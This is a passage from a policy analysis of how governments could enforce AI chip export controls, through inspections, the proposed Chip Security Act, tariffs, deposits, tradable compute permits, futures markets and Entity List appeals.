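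In Harrington's scheme, the agency sorts firms into a lenient group and a strict group. It inspects lenient firms rarely, and the only penalty for a violation is a move to the strict group. It inspects strict firms often and gives violators the maximum fine. A strict firm that passes an inspection has some chance of returning to the lenient group.

Suppose there are 1,000 data centres, keeping accurate chip records costs each one $100,000 a year, and the law caps the fine at $150,000. If the agency treated all the sites alike, it would need to inspect about 667 of them each year to make the expected fine equal the cost of compliance. With only 300 inspections, the expected fine would be $45,000, and every operator would save money by breaking the rules.

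Now suppose that the agency inspects 10 percent of lenient sites and 50 percent of strict sites each year, and lets one in five of the strict sites that pass return to the lenient group. The expected fine for a strict site is $75,000, which is still less than the cost of complying. But a strict site that complies also has a 10 percent chance each year of moving to the lenient group, where it can save $100,000 a year until an inspector catches it. If the operator values next year's money at 90 percent of this year's, being in the lenient group is worth

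$$\frac{100{,}000}{1 - 0.9 \times (1 - 0.1 - 0.1)} \approx \$357{,}000$$

more than being in the strict one. A 10 percent chance of that next year is worth about $32,000 today. Adding the $75,000 expected fine that it avoids, the operator gains about $107,000 by complying, so it spends the $100,000.

Each year, 10 percent of the lenient sites move to the strict group and 10 percent of the strict sites move back, so the two groups settle at 500 each. The agency carries out 50 inspections in the lenient group and 250 in the strict group. These 300 inspections get half the sites to comply, whereas the same number spread evenly got none to comply.

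The other half are breaking the rules at any given time. That may be tolerable for late or sloppy records, but not for diversion, because an operator needs only one year in the lenient group to sell its chips. An authority could use Harrington's groups to decide how often to visit, but it should still impose the full penalty for diversion the first time. It should also put new companies in the strict group, so that an offender can't get a clean record by registering another company.

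### Who should inspect

Private auditors could visit many more sites than government officials, but what they report depends heavily on how they are paid. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in Gujarat, India, for *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013). Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client.

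The researchers randomly chose 233 of 473 factories for a new auditing system. The regulator's partners assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when the true figure was 59 percent. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely pass a factory. The factories also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations. The experiment tested several changes together, so it can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements.

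The same design should suit chip inspections. A data centre operator that chose its own auditor would have the same influence over it as the factories had over theirs. Checking an auditor's work would be easier than in Gujarat, because a second auditor could look for the same serial numbers a few days later, while a factory's emissions change from hour to hour. The US rule on chip sales to China already requires the laboratory that tests the chips before export to have no stake in the sale.

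Chip designers and server makers know the machines best and already visit many sites to repair them. But they want to sell more chips to the same operators, so they are better suited to providing information than to judging whether operators comply. Officials of the host country can enter a building without the operator's consent, though their government may not want to find violations.

In recent years BIS has carried out roughly 1,000 to 1,500 visits a year, which it calls end-use checks, covering all kinds of controlled goods. As of 2025 it had about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad, one of whom covered Southeast Asia. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes stopping chip smuggling with BIS's resources as almost impossible.

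Nobody knows how many foreign sites hold AI chips. In a rough calculation, the 3.36 million chips that Epoch AI attributed to smaller companies and unknown owners would fill 3,360 sites if each site held 1,000. If BIS checked 300 of these sites a year and 1 percent of them had diverted their chips, it would have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one diverter. But any one diverter would have only a 9 percent chance of a visit that year, far below the 25 percent chance of a fine needed to deter the trader with the $10 million shipment.

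Paying private auditors $20,000 each to visit all 3,360 sites once a year would cost about $67 million, or $20 per chip, while the chips themselves cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Remote checks, or pings, would probably cost even less. CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and Tavenner reports that physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. The authority could ping every chip regularly, send auditors to sites where chips stopped responding, and visit some other sites at random in case someone had faked the responses.

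### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require checks of this kind. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in the House in May 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In June Huizenga offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

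The June text would require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country under a US arms embargo, or to another country that the Commerce Secretary names. The text allows four kinds:

- regular audits or inventories at the approved site;
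- regular statements by an American-headquartered company, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- ping-based location checks using software or firmware;
- any other method, or combination of methods, that the Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The Secretary could require different mechanisms for different regions and companies. An American cloud company in Japan might only have to sign a statement, while a new operator in Malaysia might face pings and audits. To rely on statements, an American company would have to show that it continuously controlled the chips, including their repair and disposal.

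The deadlines run from the day the Act becomes law:

| Step | Deadline | If the Act became law on 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on which mechanisms to use | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule and first required mechanisms | 1 year | 31 December 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | 31 December 2028 |
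| Power to require stronger mechanisms | up to 2 years after the assessment | as late as the end of 2030 |

Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the 2025 version gave the Commerce Department only 180 days to require the first mechanisms. Rehman has no legal training, but the comparison is correct, and it matters because developers replace AI chips so quickly. The June text is also weaker than the March version that Rehman quotes, which required the final rule to make companies tell BIS when a mechanism couldn't confirm that a chip was still in an approved place. Under the June text, the rule "may" include that requirement but doesn't have to. Without it, BIS might never learn that a chip had stopped responding.

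Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced. The Commerce Department could fix this in its regulations by requiring short notice and random samples. It could also decide who chooses and pays the auditors, which the June text leaves open.

The registry is optional too. The Secretary "may" keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and may require designers, sellers and others in the supply chain to provide the information. This seems to be the bill's biggest weakness, because auditors need a reliable list to identify missing chips. Regulators could include chips already abroad in the registry, but the mechanisms would become compulsory only when someone exports or transfers a chip.

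Several limits protect the industry. The text doesn't direct the Secretary to require changes to the hardware, a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, or a geofence, which would stop a chip from working outside permitted locations. It covers only chips that companies design or market for data centres, and the Secretary could waive the requirements after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. The section also wouldn't direct the Secretary to apply its requirements to chips inside the United States, so it would do little to help an authority track a domestic developer's hardware.

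The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". NVIDIA, a member, apparently said in private that tracking was feasible. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said the company's representatives had reacted to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. The representatives never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when asked to confirm it.

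NVIDIA announced a related product, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. It lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The product is only modest evidence that tracking would work against smugglers, because customers who install it to manage their own chips have no reason to deceive it. The successful location tests on rented machines have the same limitation.

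The feasibility objection is weaker against the bill as a whole than against pings, because the Secretary could begin with physical audits. The bill also limits the first requirements to techniques that are feasible on the day it becomes law. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes several methods that governments could introduce in about a year, which fits the bill's main deadline.

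Security is a more serious concern, because software that reports a chip's location could give attackers a new way in. Under the June text, the Secretary must prioritise reducing cybersecurity and confidentiality risks when considering stronger mechanisms. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that adding the Act to the defence bill has prevented proper debate about the proposal.

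The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version of the Act would add work for about ten full-time BIS employees, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. They would write the regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports to Congress. That would leave few people to inspect chips, so companies or their auditors would have to do most of the checking. The office expects very few additional people and companies to face penalties.

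On 8 December 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the final defence bill. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, lists the Chip Security Act as part of the bill, though negotiators could have changed the Act's June wording before the release. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes new requirements for businesses to track their chips and reports that the House could vote on the bill that week.

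## Fees, quotas, deposits and tradable permits

Tracking helps an authority find missing chips, but it doesn't reduce what a restricted company will pay for them. An authority can also change the financial incentives by taxing chips, rationing them, holding a deposit on each one or making companies buy permits. Economists often prefer these methods to bans because buyers can decide which uses are worth the cost. This advantage matters less when the authority cares mainly about who the buyer is.

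### Setting a price or setting a limit

Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), asked whether a planner should control an activity by setting a price or a quantity. If the planner knows all the costs and benefits, the two are equivalent, because for every quantity there is a price that produces the same result. They differ when the planner is unsure what it costs people to comply.

Suppose a government sets a fee intended to make buyers in some region forgo 200,000 AI chips. For each extra 1,000 chips they forgo, the value of the next chip to them rises by $100. If officials misjudge that value by $5,000, buyers will forgo 50,000 chips too many or too few. A quota would ensure that buyers forgo the intended number, but officials would not know how much it cost them.

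Weitzman's formula compares the two errors:

$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2}{2C''^2}\,(B'' + C'')$$

Here $\Delta$ is the expected advantage of the fee over the quota, $\sigma$ is the typical error in the estimate of buyers' costs, and $C''$ is how fast buyers' marginal cost rises ($100 per thousand chips in the example). $B''$ is how fast the benefit of withholding one more chip changes, and it is negative because that benefit shrinks as buyers forgo more chips. If that benefit shrinks by $300 per thousand chips, the quota is better by about $250 million. If it shrinks by $20 per thousand, the fee is better by about $100 million.

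Setting a quantity is safer than setting a price when missing the target slightly would do great harm. Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply the planes would be inefficient, but offering a price and hoping enough planes turned up could be disastrous. The same applies to compute if a rival needs a minimum number of chips for a dangerous training run. If each additional chip adds about the same small amount of risk, a fee is better.

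This comparison assumes that a chip does the same harm whoever holds it. If the danger comes from one company, a uniform fee can deter other buyers without stopping that company. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) values an H100 at $30,000. Suppose a university would pay up to $35,000 for one and a restricted developer up to $60,000. A $10,000 fee would stop the university from buying but not the developer. To stop the developer, the fee would have to exceed $30,000, which would more than double the price for everyone.

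*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considers a sales tax on data-centre compute, which operators could collect and developers could pass on to their users. The tax may be a sensible way to pay for the electricity and other resources AI uses, but it would ration compute by ability to pay. The authority could charge a higher fee only to restricted companies, but it would then have to identify them, and once it had, it could block the sale instead.

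### How a restriction creates the smuggler's margin

When a government blocks chip sales to one market, chips become scarce there and buyers bid up the price. A smuggler can earn the difference between that price and the price in the permitted market, before expenses.

Suppose buyers in the forbidden market would take 100,000 chips at the ordinary price of $30,000, and the price rises by $500 for every 1,000 chips they can't get. With no smuggling, the price would reach $80,000. If bribes, transport and the risk of punishment add $15,000 to smugglers' cost per chip, they will bring chips in until the price falls to $45,000, by which time 70,000 have arrived. If better enforcement raises that added cost to $30,000, the price settles at $60,000 and only 40,000 chips get through.

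A wider gap can thus be a sign that enforcement is working. But the smugglers' combined margin, before costs, has also grown from $1.05 billion to $1.2 billion, so they have more money for bribes and forged papers. The trade already attracts large operators. *5G CATS* (2026) describes the October 2026 arrest of a Californian server dealer on an indictment alleging that more than $300 million of servers reached China through Malaysia and Singapore.

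A fee on every lawful chip would narrow the gap between the smuggler's buying and selling prices, but honest buyers would pay it too. Allowing lawful sales into the forbidden market would also narrow the gap, but would supply the compute that the restriction was meant to withhold. The United States has tried a version of such sales with Nvidia's H200 chip.

### The 25 percent charge on chips for China

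The government could not easily charge NVIDIA for the right to export, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. The government charges for the import instead. According to Thompson Hine's *President Trump Announces New 25% Section 232 Tariff*, the legal basis is Proclamation 11002, issued under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president adjust import duties on national security grounds.

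The 25% Section 232 tariff took effect on 15 January 2026. It covers a narrow set of chips that importers don't intend for use in the United States, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. H200s bound for China incur the duty when they enter the United States for testing. The National Law Review advises importers to budget for the duty on H200s and AMD MI325Xs that they plan to re-export to China.

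US customs normally refunds most of the duty on imported goods that are later exported (known as drawback). The proclamation rules out drawback, according to EY (2026). Without that clause, the government would have returned nearly all the duty as each shipment left for China.

Using a law about dangerous imports to collect money on exports is odd, and a court might decide that the tariff is really an export tax. But the companies best placed to sue want the licences. *White House Details Chip Import Tariff Order Under Section 232*, a Bloomberg notice (Clifford, 2026), describes the tariff as part of a deal with NVIDIA.

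The charge doesn't help officials tell a civilian buyer from a military one, since both pay 25 percent, but it could hurt smugglers. A Chinese company that can lawfully buy a $30,000 chip for $37,500 has little reason to pay a smuggler more. That limits the smuggler's markup to about 25 percent, and a 12.5 percent chance of a fine worth twice the shipment is enough to remove that profit. This works only while the volume cap leaves chips to sell and Beijing lets them in, and only for approved buyers, since a company that BIS has refused will still pay the smuggler's price.

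The charge also gives the government a financial interest in approving sales. At an assumed border value of $30,000 per chip, the duty on the roughly 879,000 chips that BIS approved by May 2026 would be about $6.6 billion. The government has collected far less because few of those chips have shipped. The money goes to the Treasury, so the BIS official reviewing an application gains nothing by approving it. But the president and Congress decide how strict the policy is, and tightening it would now cost them revenue. Congress could reduce this conflict by setting aside part of the money for enforcement. One percent of $6.6 billion would roughly cover the earlier cost estimate for auditing 3,360 foreign sites each year.

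### Quotas for countries and buyers

A quota caps the number of chips, regardless of what buyers would pay. The diffusion framework would have set quotas by country. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also proposes limits for individual buyers. National agencies would apply them through export licences, in a system modelled on the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 countries coordinate their controls on weapons and dual-use goods.

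Under an import quota, someone has to decide who gets the scarce chips. Suppose a country may import 50,000 chips, and demand only falls to that number at a price of $40,000 per chip. Anyone with a permit to import a chip at $30,000 gains $10,000, so the permits are worth $500 million in total. If a ministry gives them away, companies will spend money lobbying or bribing it. An auction brings the permits' value to the public, but the highest bidder may be buying for a restricted company.

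A quota set well above local demand leaves room for diversion. If local companies need only 20,000 of the 50,000 chips allowed, a diverter can import the other 30,000 without exceeding the national limit. The authority should therefore investigate a sudden rise in a country's imports even when they are far below the limit. Annual purchase quotas also let compute accumulate. A buyer limited to 10,000 chips a year can have 50,000 after five years if the older ones still work.

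Limits on individual buyers are more precise, but they need the same ownership tests as a list of restricted parties, and many more companies would have to pass them.

### A refundable deposit

With a deposit, the buyer pays extra for each chip and gets the money back later by proving that the chip is still in an approved place. The best-known deposits are on bottles, and Bornstein and Bedi cite a 95 percent return rate in Michigan a year after its scheme began. For AI, they suggest one deposit based on the energy a developer uses in training, partly refundable if the model proves efficient, and another that the developer gets back if its model causes no safety problems. A deposit on the chip itself would be easier to administer, because an inspector can verify whether the chip is there.

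The deposit on a chip has to exceed the premium from reselling it. People return bottles for the deposit because an empty one is worth almost nothing elsewhere, but a chip may be worth much more to another buyer. If a restricted company will pay $45,000 for a $30,000 chip, a trader who resells it gains $15,000 and loses the deposit, so a deposit of just over $15,000 removes the profit.

An established operator is in a different position, because it has already paid the deposit and is waiting for a refund. If the refund is three years away and the operator discounts future money at 10 percent a year, each dollar of it is worth about 75 cents today. To stop the operator from selling, the deposit has to be about a third larger:

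| Resale premium on a $30,000 chip | Deposit that deters a trader | Deposit that deters an operator three years from its refund | Yearly cost of financing the larger deposit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | $3,000 | about $4,000 | $400 |
| $15,000 | $15,000 | about $20,000 | $2,000 |
| $30,000 | $30,000 | about $40,000 | $4,000 |
| $60,000 | $60,000 | about $80,000 | $8,000 |

These deposits are much smaller than the bonds needed to deter a trader who would probably never be caught. For the $10 million shipment with a 50 percent markup and a 25 percent chance of detection, the bond had to be $20 million. A deposit of $5 million would deter the same diversion, or about $6.7 million if the operator had to wait three years for the refund. The deposit can be smaller because the authority keeps it unless the holder proves that the chip is in place, whereas it can keep a bond only if it discovers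 the diversion. A shell company also can't avoid the loss by moving its assets abroad, since it has already paid.

All this depends on the proof of location. If one missing chip in five could pass the check, the deposit would have to be 25 percent larger. The holder would also need a way to recover the deposit on a chip that burned out, such as a certificate from a registered recycler.

Honest buyers can tolerate the cost of a deposit when the premium is low. An operator that put down $20,000 on each of 10,000 chips would have $200 million tied up, at a cost of $20 million a year. If the authority paid interest, it would reduce both that cost and the deposit needed, because the refund would keep more of its value. At a premium of $60,000, the deposit would be more than twice the price of the chip, and many small companies could not raise the money.

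The premium can also rise after the sale. If a new restriction raised it from $15,000 to $60,000, operators with $20,000 deposits could profit by selling their chips and forfeiting the deposits. The authority could ask for larger deposits, but operators planning to sell would be the least likely to pay. It would do better to set deposits somewhat above the premium from the start and inspect more often when black-market prices rise. A deposit, like a location check, does not stop an operator from renting the chip to a restricted company.

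### Leasing chips instead of selling them

A company that leases out chips still owns them, so it can write inspection rights into the contract, end the lease if the customer breaks the rules, and take the chips back when the lease expires. Taking them back would also keep old chips off the second-hand market, where they are hardest to trace. Because the lessor owns the servers, it has a financial reason to notice if one goes missing.

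Leasing chips instead of selling them can make diversion more profitable. Someone who buys a $30,000 chip and sells it for $45,000 makes $15,000. Someone who leases it for $1,000 a month, pays for one month and then sells it makes $44,000. A shell company also needs far less money to start leasing chips than to buy them. The lessor would have to demand a security deposit close to the black-market price from any customer it didn't know well, or keep the chips in its own building, which would make it a cloud provider.

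Leasing abroad still involves an export, so existing licence requirements would apply. The lessor would need substantial capital and would lose money when a new generation made its chips obsolete. If NVIDIA offered its chips only for lease, competition authorities would probably object. IBM preferred to lease out its machines until a 1956 antitrust settlement required it to offer them for sale as well. Leasing is therefore most promising for moderately risky customers, whom an authority might otherwise have to refuse.

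### Permits that companies can trade

In a cap-and-trade system, the government limits the total amount of an activity and issues permits that add up to the limit. Companies that can cut back cheaply sell permits to those that can't. Three proposals from 2026 would apply the idea to AI, and none was designed to keep compute from a particular company.

Bornstein and Bedi want to reduce energy use and help smaller companies compete. Large AI companies would receive free yearly allowances for inference (running finished models for users), and could sell or save any they didn't need. Each company's allowance would be

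$$A = O \times B \times C$$

where $O$ is its output, measured in computations, $B$ is a benchmark for the energy each computation should take, and $C$ is an adjustment that regulators could lower for companies that broke the rules. Companies more efficient than the benchmark would have allowances left over.

Their model also shows why companies would use less compute. A company that performs $x$ computations loses $x^{-k}$ from imperfect results, where $k$ measures how quickly more computation improves them, and pays $a$ for each computation. If allowances sell at $b$ per computation, its best choice changes from

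$$x = \left(\frac{k}{a}\right)^{\frac{1}{k+1}} \quad\text{to}\quad x = \left(\frac{k}{a+b}\right)^{\frac{1}{k+1}}$$

Every computation now uses up an allowance the company could have sold, so its real cost is $a + b$. With $k = 1$ and $b$ equal to $a$, computation falls by about 29 percent. In the model, each company's number of allowances is fixed, but under the first formula a company that doubles its output receives twice as many. That weakens the incentive to cut back and means the total isn't really capped.

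The proposal doesn't cover training, because Bornstein and Bedi think a general cap would be too harsh on research. A restricted developer could therefore train a model of any size. For inference, regulators could set the developer's adjustment factor to zero, but it could still buy all the allowances it needed from other companies.

Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes requiring permits for large training runs, with riskier developers needing more. A developer with a multiplier of 0.5 would need permits for half the computation in its training run, while one with a multiplier of 3 would need permits for three times the computation in its run. This suits domestic safety policy better, because developers could save money by improving their safeguards. But a rich developer could ignore the safeguards and buy more permits. Christoph acknowledges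 that developers might also divide their work to stay below the size at which permits are required, and that monitoring could turn into government surveillance of private research.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes the third proposal, which comes from a scenario called Plan A. Governments would cap the production of robots and compute, sell permits to the highest bidder and share the revenue among citizens. A commentary, *Plan A by AI 2040*, puts the limit at fourfold growth a year, which in the scenario allows the United States 5 billion H100-equivalent chips in 2032. A cap like this could slow AI development as a whole, which no ban on individual buyers would do. Charging before the chips exist also makes the payment harder to evade. But the permits "can be freely traded", so anyone could end up holding them.

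Trading works well for carbon dioxide because a tonne does the same damage whichever factory emits it. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, which extends Weitzman's analysis, finds that fixed limits can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods aren't perfect substitutes. A thousand chips at a hospital are a poor substitute for a thousand at a military laboratory, so a trade between them could change the danger without changing the total number of chips.

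A permit system could still exclude a restricted company if the permit registry refused to open an account for it. The system would also have to require permits from the final user of the compute. Otherwise an eligible company could buy the permits, train the model and hand it over to the restricted company.

### Fraud in carbon and fuel-credit markets

Almost anyone could open an account in the European Union's carbon market, and around 2009 some traders used this to steal value added tax (VAT). They bought allowances from another EU country without paying VAT, sold them at home with the tax added, and disappeared without passing it on. On a sale of €1 million at a 20 percent rate, the trader kept €200,000 in tax. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated the losses at about €5 billion and thought fraud made up as much as 90 percent of trading in some countries. Governments largely stopped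 it by making the buyer account for the tax, so the seller never held the money.

Thieves also stole the allowances themselves. In 2010 they tricked account holders into revealing passwords, and that November they took 1.6 million allowances from the Romanian branch of the cement company Holcim. In January 2011, about 475,000 disappeared from accounts in the Czech registry, and the European Commission suspended transfers throughout the EU. Stolen allowances could pass through several national registries before their owner noticed, and by then someone else had usually bought them.

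The Commission responded with much stricter rules. Applicants for an account had to prove their identity and address, and registries could refuse people under investigation for fraud or money laundering. Transfers needed a second confirmation, and many took effect only after 26 hours. A compute permit registry should have such checks from its first day, because a restricted company could do more harm by using permits than a thief could by selling them.

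The EU also decided that someone who bought an allowance in good faith could keep it even if it had been stolen. The rule makes buyers more willing to trade, but it leaves the victim with the loss and gives buyers less reason to ask where an allowance came from.

The United States took the opposite approach with renewable fuel, holding refiners responsible for using invalid credits even if they had been deceived. Refiners must obtain a credit for each gallon of renewable fuel that the law requires of them, and producers create the credits when they make the fuel. Rodney Hailey, who ran Clean Green Fuel in Maryland, sold more than 32 million credits for about $9 million without producing any fuel. A judge sentenced him to more than 12 years in prison, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required the refiners that had used his credits to buy replacements and pay penalties.

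This rule gave buyers a strong reason to investigate, but it was expensive for each refiner to visit each producer. Many bought only from large, familiar companies, which hurt honest small producers. In 2014 the EPA created a voluntary system in which independent auditors check the producers. A refiner that buys audited credits in good faith can avoid a penalty if they turn out to be invalid, though it generally still has to replace them.

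A similar rule would suit compute permits. Buyers of false permits should have to replace them, because otherwise the fraud would effectively raise the cap. But they should not be fined if an approved auditor had checked the seller. New sellers could post a bond to cover the cost of replacing any false permits they sell.

### Compute exchanges and futures

Companies already trade compute without a permit system. Some online markets match owners of idle chips with people who want to rent them, and others let customers resell time they have reserved. In August 2026, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures exchanges, asked for public advice on this trade. Its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) describes a fragmented market where companies mostly negotiate prices in private and dominant firms may be able to manipulate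 them.

A futures contract fixes a price now for something in the future. CME Group (2026), the largest American futures exchange, planned to launch two contracts on 5 October, based on indexes of rental prices for H100s and B200s. Each contract represents a month's rent. At $2 an hour, a 730-hour month on one H100 costs $1,460. If a cloud customer buys the contract at that price and the index rises to $2.50, the customer receives $365, which makes up for the higher rent it pays its provider.

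Rival exchanges Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) and Architect are developing similar contracts that use different price benchmarks, according to *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* (Chmiel, 2026). Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Great Question. Let's Break It Down* (2026) notes that federal policy favours such a market, partly to help start-ups and academics get compute.

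CME missed its October date because it didn't yet have regulatory approval, as The Information's *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* had predicted in September. CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, had already complained about the long review and pointed out that the prediction market Kalshi offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*). By late October the CFTC had received more than 100 responses, according to *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026).

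The CFTC expects most compute contracts to settle in cash at first. A restricted company could use one to protect itself against rising prices, but it would receive only money. Anti-money-laundering law would still require brokers to check their customers, and the CFTC asks whether compute raises greater concerns than other commodities.

If a contract settles by delivering compute, its final holder can use the chips. Suppose a Japanese bank reserves 300 H200s for March and sells the reservation to a trading firm, which sells it to a Singaporean company with a Chinese parent. The data centre operator checked the bank but may never have heard of the Singaporean company. An exchange could check everyone who opens an account, but a company's owners can change after it joins and before it takes delivery. The exchange could also check every trade, but this would be slow, and most of the checks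 would be wasted because traders usually close their positions before delivery.

The best time for a full check is just before the operator gives someone access to the machines. The exchange could require the contract's final holder to name the actual user and its beneficial owners several days in advance. If the user failed the check, the contract could settle in cash, so that the operator still got paid and the restricted company got no compute. The operator should also forbid the user to share its login details or sublet the machines outside the exchange.

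An exchange could also add up a customer's purchases from different operators, a total that no single operator can see. If the Singaporean company took delivery of 300 H200s from each of four unconnected operators, each would see 4,749,600 TPP, well below the 12,000,000 that triggers the US licence requirement. The exchange would see all 1,200 chips, or nearly 19 million TPP. But it would miss anything the company rented privately, and the CFTC believes private contracts account for most of the market's value.

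## Mistakes, appeals and conflicting laws

A gatekeeper can mistakenly serve a customer that the law forbids it to serve, or refuse one that the law allows. Authorities usually fine gatekeepers only for the first mistake. They seldom hear about the second, because a start-up that can't rent chips has nobody to report it to.

### Why small customers lose first

A simple calculation shows when a provider will overcomply. Suppose it would earn a profit $m$ from a customer and thinks there is a probability $q$ that the customer is restricted. If the authority catches a share $p$ of violations and fines each one $f$, refusing is the better choice when

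$$q \times p \times f > m$$

Now suppose a law fined cloud providers as US export law fines sellers, at about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Chips rent for $2 an hour, the provider keeps 20 percent as profit, and the authority catches a quarter of violations:

| Customer | Rent | Provider's profit | Expected fine if the customer is restricted | Suspicion above which refusing pays |
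|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up renting 8 chips for a month | $11,680 | $2,336 | $93,500 | 2.5% |
| Company renting 800 chips for a year | $14.0 million | $2.8 million | $7.0 million | 40% |

The provider would turn away the start-up even if it was 97 percent sure the start-up was lawful. It could investigate first, but a $2,000 check would use up most of the profit. The minimum fine is therefore most likely to exclude the customers who could do the least harm with the chips.

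Banks under pressure to stop money laundering have dropped whole classes of customers, a practice known as de-risking. In 2013 Barclays told about 250 money-transfer firms that it would close their accounts. One was Dahabshiil, which carried much of the money that Somalis abroad sent home. It won a temporary injunction in London by arguing that Barclays might be abusing a dominant position, and the two later settled. In a 2015 World Bank survey, three-quarters of large international banks reported a decline in the accounts they held for foreign banks. Some of those accounts were unprofitable, so fear of fines explains only part of the decline.

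Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki studied payments between banks in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016). They found that after the Financial Action Task Force listed a country as having weak controls, the number of payments it received from abroad fell by up to 10 percent.

In the compute market, start-ups would suffer because they have no trading history, and universities because one cluster may serve students and visitors from thirty countries and their budgets are too small to interest a provider's compliance staff. An honest Malaysian company would have to overcome the suspicion that BIS has cast on its whole country.

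Businesses also react to a label more broadly than the law requires. In January 2021 the Pentagon listed the phone maker Xiaomi as a Communist Chinese military company, which barred Americans from holding its shares but not from buying its phones. A major European customer then cancelled a planned partnership, and two other large customers said they would have to focus on other brands, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021).

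An authority could reduce overcompliance by promising not to penalise a provider for serving small customers. Similarly, EU law gives every lawful resident the right to a basic payment account, which helps people whom banks would rather avoid. But the promise must also cover the provider's suppliers, because chip sellers have refused to supply data centres even for rentals that the November 2026 rule allows.

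### Asking to leave the Entity List

A company that BIS has listed by mistake can ask to be removed, a right that BIS (2008) added to the regulations. It sends its reasons, in English, to the chair of the interdepartmental committee that decides on listings. PolicyRisk's *Commerce Seeks Input on Entity List Removal Requests* puts the time needed at about 15 hours per request. That seems low for a company that has to guess at the evidence against it.

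Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee must vote within 30 days after the chair circulates the request, unless the members unanimously postpone the vote. BIS warns that it reviews each request internally before sending it to the committee, which can add time. A department that loses the vote can appeal to two higher committees and then to the president, but the company can't appeal within the agency. The regulation requires the reply to state the decision but not the reasons for it.

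Mistakes are hard to correct because removal, unlike listing, requires a unanimous vote. Suppose four departments vote, and each independently judges a company correctly 80 percent of the time:

| Rule | Chance that a wrongly listed company gets off | Chance that a rightly listed company gets off |
|---|---|---|
| All four must vote to remove it | 41% | 0.2% |
| Three of the four must vote to remove it | 82% | 3% |
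| The entry lapses unless three of the four vote to keep it | 97% | 18% |

Real departments share intelligence and so tend to make the same mistakes, which would narrow the gaps between the rules. Still, the unanimity rule makes sense only if releasing one dangerous company is far worse than keeping many harmless ones on the list. That may be true of a missile maker, but it is much less plausible for a company that BIS has confused with another of the same name. Under the unanimity rule, a single department can keep that company on the list indefinitely.

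### What the courts will check

Companies normally challenge US agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge review whether the agency had evidence for its decision and explained it. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most BIS decisions from that review. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered a challenge to one such decision. BIS had listed Changji, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, for using forced labour, which Changji denied. To win, the company had to show that BIS had plainly violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute. The court had earlier compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", meaning a long shot, and it refused Changji an injunction.

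Xiaomi did better because the Administrative Procedure Act does apply to the Pentagon's list. The Pentagon's case was a two-page memo that misquoted the statute and relied on two facts, that Xiaomi was investing in 5G and AI and that its chief executive had received a government award for entrepreneurs. Xiaomi's competitors were also investing in 5G and AI, and more than 500 people had won the award, including the heads of an infant-formula company and a chilli-sauce brand.

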